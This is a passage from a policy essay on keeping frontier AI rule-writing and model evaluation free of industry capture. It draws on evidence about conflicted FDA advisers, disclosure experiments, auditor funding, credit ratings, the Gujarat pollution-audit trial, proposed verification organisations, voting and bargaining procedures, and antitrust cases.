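Cooling-off periods deal with that prospect by restricting what people can do after they leave. The former prime minister Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025. Under the conditions in the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025), he could not lobby the government for Anthropic, start contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for government contracts for two years from his last day in office. The committee saw no sign that Sunak had made decisions in office in the hope of this job, and he said he would give the money to charity.

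Fourteen months had already passed since he left office, so most of these conditions had only about ten months left to run. That may be long enough for inside information about AI policy to go out of date, but a former prime minister's contacts stay useful for much longer. The conditions also let him give the company strategic advice, so a drafter under similar terms could still expect a well-paid job at a lab and might favour that lab when writing the rules. To remove that incentive, the body would have to ban such employment for several years and probably pay drafters enough to make up for it.

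Other British politicians have made moves like Sunak's. *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026) reports that the former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI and that the MP Tom Tugendhat took a paid role at an AI analytics firm, with a two-year ban on lobbying for it. Long bans could discourage able people from joining a rule-writing body, especially mid-career engineers whose other possible employers are mostly labs.

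### How conflicted experts vote

Drug regulation offers better evidence than AI on how much such conflicts matter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug, and many of those experts have worked for drug companies. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of committee members recused themselves.

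Lurie's team then recounted the votes on specific drugs without the conflicted experts. The margins usually became less favourable to the drug, but the majority position stayed the same in every vote. This is only partly reassuring, because a recount can't show whether a conflicted expert changed other people's minds during the discussion.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) covered a longer period, from 1997 to 2011, and separated kinds of conflict. Experts with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it. Experts who sat on that company's advisory board but on no competitor's had about five times the odds. If an expert without ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, the chance would be about 60 per cent for the first group and 83 per cent for the second.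 Experts with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

Companies may recruit advisers who already like their products, so the ties may not have caused the votes. The distinction between the two kinds of tie is still useful for a rule-writing body. An academic with grants from five labs may be fairly neutral on a clause that favours one of them over the others. An FDA committee usually considers one company's drug, but many AI clauses affect all labs in the same way. On those clauses, five grants probably give her more reason to side with the industry than one would.

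### When disclosure makes advice worse

Many bodies let conflicted members take part as long as they disclose their interests. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jar more closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The researchers disclosed the second arrangement to some of the guessers.

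| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| From an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| From a high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| From a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. They may have been trying to offset the scepticism they expected, or have felt that the warning excused them. The guessers became more sceptical, but not enough to cancel out the extra exaggeration. The advice rose by $4.00 and their guesses by $1.33, so disclosure left the guessers worse off and the advisers better off.

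The advisers were students who would never meet the guessers again. Committee members meet repeatedly and have reputations to lose, which should restrain them. Disclosure also seems to work better when people can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers were more likely to avoid conflicts of interest when they had to disclose them. An academic who would have to publicly disclose a lab's grant may turn it down, but an employee of the lab has no such choice. A body also needs disclosure to apply a balance rule, since it can't classify members whose sources of income it doesn't know. But it should not treat a declaration as a reason to let a conflicted member vote.

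### What strict exclusion costs

If conflicts of interest bias votes and disclosure does not fix this, a body could exclude everyone who has one, but the FDA's experience suggests that it would then struggle to find enough experts. Congress told the agency in 2007 to reduce the rate at which it let conflicted experts take part, then dropped the requirement in 2012 after complaints that seats were hard to fill. A study that the FDA commissioned from Eastern Research Group in 2007 found that members who needed permission to take part because of a conflict tended to have more expertise than the others. The shortage would probably be worse in frontier AI, since few qualified people work outside the labs.

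An invented example shows when excluding lab experts is worth it. Suppose the right amount of testing for a model is 1,000 hours. Outsiders get this right on average, but a typical outsider is 300 hours too high or too low. Lab experts' estimates are typically only 100 hours from their group's average, but that average is 800 because they share a bias towards less testing. If a body averages the estimates of n independent drafters, its typical error is √(b² + s²/n), where b is the shared bias and s is the typical spread of individual estimates.

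| Number of drafters | Typical error with outsiders | Typical error with lab experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 hours | 224 hours |
| 2 | 212 hours | 212 hours |
| 9 | 100 hours | 203 hours |

A single lab expert does better than a single outsider. With more than two drafters, outsiders do better, because their mistakes tend to cancel out while the lab experts' shared bias remains. This only holds if the outsiders make independent mistakes. If nine outsiders all rely on a lab's briefing that lowers their estimates by 200 hours, the same amount as the lab experts' bias, their typical error is 224 hours, which is worse than that of nine lab experts. Excluding lab staff therefore achieves little unless the remaining drafters have their own sources of information.

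The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, can invite an expert who has essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest to join a meeting as an "invited specialist". The specialist can answer questions and explain data, but can't chair the group, draft the text that interprets the cancer evidence or take part in the final evaluation. The EU Code of Practice similarly separates input from drafting by using independent chairs.

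A body that writes AI rules could adopt this arrangement and bring in specialists from several competing labs to check one another's claims. Where the labs have the same interests, as on the total amount of testing, the voting members would have to check the claims themselves. They would need computing power and access to the models to do this, and the labs currently supply much of both.

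## Who pays for the rules and the testing

A lab can influence a rule-writing body without a vote on it. If the lab pays part of the body's budget, it can stop paying. If it hires the examiner who tests its models, it can hire someone more agreeable next year. It can also refuse to let outsiders test a model before release. A lab rarely has to do any of this, or even threaten to, because people who depend on it can guess what would annoy it.

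Evaluators' access to models matters as much as their funding. In July 2026 Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that labs grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and for one release at a time. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report on one model therefore needs the same lab's permission to examine the next. Even a body with a guaranteed budget would need a legal right to examine the models.

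### Four sources of money

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the non-profit institute AVERI to promote independent audits of labs. AVERI relies on voluntary contributions. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Fortune (2026). Its funders include philanthropies, an AI insurance company, and current and former lab employees below executive level. A donor who dislikes AVERI's work can stop giving. Having many donors makes AVERI less dependent on each one, but it doesn't remove the temptation to avoid offending them.

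Donors may also expect something in return. In 2001 the foundation behind international accounting standards asked the energy company Enron for $500,000 over five years. Enron's chief accountant wanted to know whether the money would bring access to the people who set the standards, according to an email from Enron's auditor that became public after Enron collapsed.

An examiner whom the developer chooses and pays, like the auditors under the White House accord, is the easiest to punish, because one company can do it alone and without giving a reason. The examiner also greatly influences what the rules require, even if someone else writes them. If a law requires "adequate" safeguards, in practice that means whatever examiners accept as adequate.

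A compulsory levy prevents companies from withholding money when they dislike a rule. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a private body that writes the accounting rules for American companies. Until 2002 it depended partly on contributions from accounting firms and the companies that had to follow its rules. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes public companies pay an annual fee to fund the board, roughly in proportion to their market value.

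The levy did not stop Congress from trying to overrule FASB. In 1993, before the levy existed, the board proposed that companies treat the stock options they give employees as an expense, which would have reduced their reported profits. Companies protested, the Senate condemned the plan by 88 votes to 9, and FASB settled for requiring disclosure. When FASB tried again in 2004, the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 to block most of the rule, but the Senate never took up the bill and the rule went ahead. The levy may have helped, but the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 had also made the companies' case much harder to defend.

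A levy that expires gives the payers some of their power back. Every five years, Congress has to renew the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry before each renewal.

Public money frees a body from financial dependence on the companies but leaves it dependent on legislators, whom the companies can lobby. In 1996, after the gun lobby had campaigned against firearms research at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Congress took $2.6 million from the agency's budget, the same amount the agency had spent on that research the year before.

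| Source of money | Who can punish an unwelcome rule or finding | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | Any large donor | Not giving again |
| Fees to an examiner the developer chooses | The developer | Hiring another examiner |
| Compulsory levy | Legislators, or an official who approves the budget | A new law or a public budget decision |
| Public money | Legislators and ministers | A cut in the next budget |

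The levy is the best protected of the four, because cutting the body's funding to punish it usually takes a public decision by many people. Its main drawback is that the companies and the public will find it equally hard to cut the funding if the body writes bad rules.

### What went wrong with credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the debt. An issuer could then ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. This gave the agencies a strong reason to be lenient about mortgage securities, because a few banks issued so many of them that losing one client was expensive. The US government's inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top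 rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

Bad forecasting could explain much of this, because the agencies' models did not allow for a nationwide fall in house prices. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies that suggest payment mattered too. Griffin and Tang found that, at one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between the teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

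In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the agencies to collect fees upfront, so that an agency would earn something even if the issuer disliked its opinion. But the issuer still chose which agency to hire and could take its next deal elsewhere.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call issuer-paid ratings the closest analogy to labs paying their own evaluators. The problem could be worse in AI because the field has only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator that lost one as a client might lose much of its income.

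### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test a different way of paying auditors. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. The regulator could ban dishonest auditors, and no plant could use the same firm for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, and plants reported paying only about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

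The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

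At the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants under the old system. The results for airborne particles show that auditors had tended to falsely report figures just below the legal limit, which made a plant look compliant without seeming too clean.

| Readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the particle limit | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
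| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring firms that were more honest.

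Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because it was mainly the worst polluters that cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times.

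The researchers changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, and that a higher fee would achieve little if nobody checked the work. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

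The experiment tested auditing but not rule-writing, because the law had already set the pollution limits and nobody in the study could change them. If labs paid into a central pool but also persuaded officials to adopt a weak safety standard, honest auditors would accurately report that every lab met it. Auditing is also harder for AI than for pollution. Two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Two honest evaluators might therefore reach different results.

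*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests something close to the Gujarat system. Each leading company would pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and regularly rotate them between companies, so no lab could dismiss its own assessor. But the contributions would be voluntary, and the labs' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would provide the first money. The labs could still end the scheme together, or one large lab could weaken it by leaving. A law making the payments compulsory would fix this.

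Auditors of AI labs should probably rotate more slowly than those in Gujarat, who could do their job in a few one-day visits. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor who must first learn a client's business should stay for more than a year. That probably applies to anyone examining a lab's training methods and security.

### Licensed private verifiers

Several American proposals would have private organisations examine labs under a government licence. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls her version "regulatory markets". Governments would set safety goals and license private regulators, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Supporters hope competing private experts can update their methods faster than a government agency.

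*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, would make oversight optional. A lab that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Several private bodies would compete to certify labs. Ball acknowledges that this could lead to a race to the bottom, and his plan has the government authorise and oversee the bodies. A government could go further by ending the legal protection of every lab that a negligent body had certified. Labs would then have a reason to avoid bodies known to be lenient.

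Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that turned his idea into model legislation. Such a private body is now usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO). Fathom argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that this approach keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. But separate organisations can still depend on one another for money.

The most demanding version is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each developer would have to retain a licensed IVO to assess continuously whether the developer's safeguards against catastrophic risk were adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer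 could not ask for changes first.

The bill would also give IVOs a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. A lab that denied this access or broke another duty towards its IVO could be fined up to $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day and could hardly ignore such a fine, but a company with twenty times the revenue might.

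IVOs would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on their independence every year. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, and the lab had ignored it. This would discourage careless approvals, but it might encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every flaw they can think of.

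Connecticut has passed a law that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot scheme. A certificate from an IVO would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely.

### What became of California's bill

The legislative record shows that SB 813, California's bill on IVOs, became law in 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's laws. However, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the bill failed in the 2026 session.

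LawAI may have had an earlier version of the bill in mind. CalMatters' record of the drafts shows that the attorney general would originally have licensed the private bodies. If one of these bodies had certified a developer's model, courts would have presumed in a lawsuit over harm that the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed both provisions. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but does not have to accept its conclusion, and no company has to hire an IVO.

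The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for choosing IVOs. It lets an IVO charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the company can still replace the IVO the following year. The working groups that help develop the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so AI companies will also have a say in who is qualified to assess them.

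### The case for insurance instead

LawAI objects that under these schemes developers would typically choose and pay their own examiners, as issuers do with credit rating agencies. Fathom defends the FRONTIER Act, arguing that it holds all IVOs to one public standard and lets the government revoke an IVO's licence if its work proves unreliable.

An invented example shows when the threat of losing its licence would deter an IVO from approving weak safeguards. Suppose an IVO earns $2 million a year in profit from each lab it examines. It expects to keep a lab as a client for five years if it approves the lab's weak safeguards, and to lose the lab immediately if it refuses, so refusing costs it $10 million. An IVO with five such clients would lose $50 million if the government discovered the false approval and revoked its licence. Refusing would therefore be more profitable if the chance of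 discovery were above 20 per cent.

An IVO with only one client would lose the same $10 million whether it refused approval or was caught giving a false one. Unless discovery were certain, it would expect to lose less by giving the false approval. Few companies are large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, so some IVOs might well have only one client. Fines or concern for their reputation could keep them honest, but so could the Gujarat method. If the government assigned IVOs to labs for a fixed term, an IVO would no longer lose its client by refusing approval.

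LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. A lab could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that misjudged the lab, or was lenient to win its business, would have to pay when the lab harmed someone. LawAI argues that insurers already act as private regulators because they want fewer claims and cheaper premiums. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that monitor how people drive.

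But insurers need to know what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how those customers govern them, or whether the promised safeguards exist. That analysis concerns businesses that use AI, but an insurer of labs would face a similar problem. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that outsiders have no independent way to tell a lab with excellent safety from a mediocre one. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Insurers of frontier AI would probably need something like an IVO to give them this information.

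Insurers also have little reason to worry about losses above a policy's limit. An insurer that gave a lab $1 billion of cover would lose the same amount whether an accident did $1 billion or $50 billion of damage. It would have a strong reason to prevent frequent smaller accidents and a weaker one to prevent the rare disasters that frontier AI rules are mainly about. The two approaches could work together, with insurers hiring the IVOs and governments dealing with the risks that insurers can't cover.

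### Keeping the labs' money away from the standards

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate three jobs that a single AI standards body might otherwise do with the same money. The first is writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for this. The second is building and maintaining shared testing equipment, which the labs would fund through an engineering body such as MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The third is evaluating the models.

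Funding the rules separately from the testing makes sense because the labs' money does the most harm where people decide what counts as safe. A lab that refused to pay for computers could delay tests but could not lower the standard its model had to meet. Writing specifications is also much cheaper than testing, so governments or philanthropies could more easily fund it without the labs. FINRA, which the industry funds through fees, does not separate its money for rules from its money for examinations.

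Finding neutral funding would be harder than the proposal suggests. Governments have their own stake in AI, and a philanthropist may own shares in a lab or want development to stop. Several funders with different interests, each committed for several years, would be safer than one. The long commitment matters because a funder that renews its grant every year can retaliate for a specification it dislikes almost as easily as a lab can.

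The labs could also influence the standards by choosing which testing tools to fund. If they paid for excellent tools to test whether a model can help with hacking, but none to test whether it deceives its developers, specification writers would be tempted to require only the tests that evaluators could already run. The specification writers should therefore decide which tools the industry's money buys.

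## Voting, bargaining and division procedures

Careful selection and neutral funding can weaken the interests that members bring to a rule-writing body, but most bodies will still include people with a stake in the rules. Some procedures therefore let members pursue their own advantage and rely on how they vote, make offers or revise a draft to prevent a one-sided text.

### How many votes a text should need

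Buchanan and Tullock, who compared constitution-writers to card players before the deal, also asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it can act. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* weighs two costs for each member. The external cost is what she expects to lose when others adopt decisions against her interest. It falls as more votes are required and reaches zero under unanimity, because she can then block anything that would harm her. The decision cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises as more votes are required. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

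As an invented example, suppose a nine-member body needs k votes to adopt a text, the external cost is 90(1 − k/9) = 90 − 10k, and the decision cost is k². Each additional vote required lowers the external cost by 10. The fifth vote adds 9 to the decision cost, so requiring it lowers the total cost, but the sixth adds 11 and would raise the total. The best threshold is therefore five votes, with a total cost of 65.

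| Votes required | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if the external cost doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 81 | 161 |
| 3 | 60 | 9 | 69 | 129 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 65 | 105 |
| 7 | 20 | 49 | 69 | 89 |
| 8 | 10 | 64 | 74 | 84 |
| 9 | 0 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

If a bad decision could do members twice as much harm, each additional vote required would save 20. Even the ninth vote adds only 17 to the decision cost, so the body should then require unanimity.

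Unanimity is better than eight votes by only 3, though, and k² may understate its decision cost. Buchanan and Tullock point out that when a text needs fewer votes, members can ignore someone who makes unreasonable demands and find another supporter. Under unanimity they need everyone's consent, so any member can hold out for most of the benefit. If holding out added more than 3 to the decision cost of unanimity, eight votes would be better.

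They concluded that different decisions need different voting thresholds. They expected people to want near unanimity before a group could restrict established rights such as property, but to accept fewer votes for ordinary public business. A rule-writing body could likewise require five votes for the format of incident reports and eight for a clause that makes labs hand over trade secrets. But its members might disagree about which rights are established. A lab could claim a right to release its models, and a patient a right to keep her hospital records safe from those models.

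The calculation also leaves out non-members. Nine labs could unanimously adopt a rule that imposes a loss of 500 on the public, and the external cost in the table would still be zero. If the public loses the same amount at every threshold, no choice of k would reduce that loss. The body would have to admit other members or let someone outside it reject the text.

Unanimity also gives every lab a veto. Where no rule exists yet, a lab that wants none can reject every text or demand a weaker clause in return for its vote. If a text needs only five of nine votes, that lab needs four allies to block it. Whatever the voting rule, a lab can still refuse to join a voluntary scheme.

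### Cut-and-choose

Two children can share a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. The cutter makes the pieces equal because she will get the piece the other child rejects. In rule-writing, one side would draft two options and the other would pick one.

Having one side write the options and the other choose between them fails if both sides must follow the chosen option. Suppose a leading lab wants mandatory testing for every model that costs more than $50 million to train, while a start-up wants the threshold at $200 million. If the lab writes the options, it can offer $50 million and $40 million. The start-up will pick $50 million, which is what the lab wanted. The writer needs to risk getting the worse share, so the options must divide duties between the two sides.

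Suppose a closed lab and an open-weight developer agree that one of them will have a low threshold for hacking tests and the other a low threshold for biology tests. They must also split 100 days of staff work at a test centre. The lab divides these duties into two bundles, the developer picks one, and the lab takes the other. Either low threshold would cost the lab $6 million. The low threshold for hacking tests would cost the developer $8 million, and the one for biology tests $2 million. Each day of staff work costs either company $100,000.

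If the lab knows nothing about the developer's costs, it can protect itself by putting 50 days of work in each bundle. The developer then picks the biology tests and pays $7 million in total, and the lab pays $11 million. If the lab does know the developer's costs, it can put 79 of the 100 days in the biology bundle. The developer will still pick that bundle, because it would cost the developer $9.9 million and the other would cost $10.1 million, and the lab will pay $8.1 million instead of $11 million.

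Labs hire one another's engineers, so the company that divides may well know roughly what the tests would cost its rival. Drawing lots for the role of divider would give both companies the same chance of this advantage.

Cut-and-choose does not require either bundle to protect anyone besides the two companies. If both would rather do less testing, the lab can leave the biology tests out of both bundles, and both companies will save money. Someone else must therefore fix the total amount of testing before they divide it. Even then, the tests a model undergoes should depend on how dangerous it is, not on what is cheapest for its developer, so cut-and-choose is better suited to sharing fees and staff time than to setting thresholds.

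### Final-offer arbitration

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one proposal and the arbitrator must adopt one of them unchanged. Major League Baseball has used it for salary disputes since the 1970s. An exaggerated proposal is likely to lose, whereas an arbitrator who could choose any figure might split the difference, which would encourage both sides to exaggerate.

The two sides make more moderate offers when they can better predict the arbitrator's view. In 1983, Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill analysed the case where she picks the offer closer to her own view. Suppose the two sides' beliefs about that view follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A side that makes a more extreme offer gains more if it wins but is less likely to win. If both sides care only about the average outcome, these effects balance when the offers are σ√(2π) apart, or about 2.5σ.

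Suppose a patients' group wants a low training-cost threshold for testing and a lab wants a high one. Both expect the arbitrator to favour about $100 million, with a standard deviation of σ. If σ is $10 million, they will propose roughly $87 million and $113 million, and if it is $40 million, roughly $50 million and $150 million. Frontier AI has no settled science of testing, so arbitrators would be hard to predict and the offers would probably stay far apart.

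A side can also hide a bad clause in a proposal that is better overall. The arbitrator could avoid this by choosing each clause separately, but the chosen clauses might not fit together.

Final-offer arbitration protects the public poorly when both offers come from labs. If one lab proposes $500 million and another $600 million, the arbitrator must pick one of the two, even if she is sure $100 million would be best. She would need the power to reject both offers, or outsiders would need the right to submit one. Labs would also appear before arbitrators far more often than patients' groups. If both sides have to approve each appointment, an arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to please the labs.

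### The single negotiating text

A mediator can avoid rival proposals by writing one draft and asking each side what is wrong with it. Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised this method in *Getting to Yes* (1981), which describes how American mediators used it in the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel. Neither side had to retreat from a draft of its own, because the mediators wrote all 23 drafts over 13 days before asking both sides to accept or reject the result.

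In a dispute over testing, the mediator might start with a threshold of $100 million. The patients' group might object that a $60 million model could be just as dangerous, and a start-up might object that it couldn't afford the tests. The mediator could then lower the threshold to $50 million and add free public testing for small firms. The two sides might never have found this solution if they had argued only about the threshold.

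People usually amend a draft instead of replacing it, so a mediator's first draft has a lot of influence. Her later drafts improve only for the people she consults. If she consults three labs, and in each round removes the duty that all three dislike most, the text will get steadily weaker even though she has no stake in it. She could also consult outsiders in every round, but few charities could study 23 drafts in 13 days.

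### Negotiated rulemaking in the United States

US agencies have let affected parties bargain over binding regulations since the 1980s, in a process called negotiated rulemaking. An agency sets up a committee of regulated companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* explains that members weigh their priorities and make trade-offs until they have a draft that all of them can accept. Consensus means unanimity unless the committee unanimously agrees to a lower threshold. The agency normally publishes the draft as its proposed rule, and anyone can comment before it becomes final.

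If the talks fail, the agency can write the rule itself, so a company can veto the committee's draft but not the regulation. In the 1980s one party left talks on protecting farmworkers from pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule anyway, although nearly seven years after the talks were announced.

Supporters expected negotiation to produce rules faster and with fewer lawsuits. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) found little evidence of either. By the end of 1996, agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules, out of more than 47,000 final rules since 1983. The EPA's 12 negotiated rules took 1,013 days on average, compared with 1,108 days for a sample of its more substantial rules that other researchers had studied. Coglianese counted from the day the agency publicly announced the talks, which left out months of preparation, so this three-month saving may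 not be real.

Officials and scholars often claimed that 80 per cent of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. According to court records, 26 per cent of rules issued between 1987 and 1991 were challenged, as were 35 per cent of significant rules under two major environmental laws. Six of the 12 negotiated rules were challenged, but the sample is too small to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If every rule had a 35 per cent chance of a challenge, six or more out of 12 would be challenged about a fifth of the time.

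Some of the challengers had taken part in the talks, but others had not. In one case, furniture makers, suppliers of wood coatings and environmental groups agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern". The furniture industry did not use those chemicals, so it lost little by listing them. Three chemical industry trade associations, which had not been on the committee, challenged the list in court. Another rule made road tanker companies liable for petrol that failed a new standard, although their association had not taken part in the talks. These outsiders could afford lawyers, but other groups left out of such talks may not be able to.

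Philip Harter, a leading advocate of negotiated rulemaking, dismissed Coglianese's findings as "meaningless". He noted, for instance, that a new act of Congress had delayed one negotiated rule. Coglianese replied that such events delay ordinary rules too. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, added that Harter had given no credible evidence that negotiation led to better rules.

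Freeman and Langbein (2000) argued in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* that speed and lawsuits were not the most important tests of regulatory negotiation. They drew on a study by Langbein and Neil Kerwin of participants in EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated a rule reported learning more, were more satisfied and thought better of the rule than those who had gone through the ordinary process. The EPA seemed about equally responsive to outside groups under both processes. Negotiation put a heavier burden on small groups, but this did not seem to give richer participants undue influence over the result.

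The EPA helped fund this research, though 95 per cent of participants still named something they disliked. A more serious problem is that Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as a rule's acceptability to the people who helped develop it. A rule that two labs agreed on to shut out a third would therefore count as legitimate. Freeman and Langbein answer, correctly, that participants' satisfaction need not come at the public's expense, but the study did not measure whether it had.

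Negotiation might also be too slow for much of frontier AI. The 35 rules took 835 days on average, while the leading AI model has usually led for only weeks. A committee could more sensibly negotiate lasting questions, such as who should receive incident reports, and leave test methods to an agency that can revise them quickly.

### What antitrust law says about rivals who write standards

In negotiated rulemaking, a government agency issues the final rule. When competitors write a private standard by themselves, antitrust law limits them by prohibiting agreements that unreasonably restrain competition.

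The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned a company that manipulated a vote without breaking the standards body's rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 Indian Head asked the association to approve plastic conduit, tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings. A professional panel agreed, and the proposal then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting.

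Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. One of them was a sales director's wife. The companies spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164. The recruits made up 29 per cent of voters, so a one-third limit on steel interests might not have kept them all out.

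Scientists had some reason to fear that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes, and the jury accepted that Allied acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe. The jury still found Allied liable and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. By 1987 the association had approved plastic conduit for all buildings.

Allied said its real aim was to influence the governments that adopt the code. Companies that jointly lobby a government are normally immune from antitrust claims, even if they want to hurt a competitor. Seven of the nine justices refused to extend that immunity to Allied. They held that a company can be liable for a private standard's direct effects on the market if it helped decide the standard and had a financial stake in the outcome. Obeying the standards body's rules does not protect the company if those rules fail to stop interested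 members from biasing the result. Companies can still lobby governments together and present accurate evidence to a neutral standards body.

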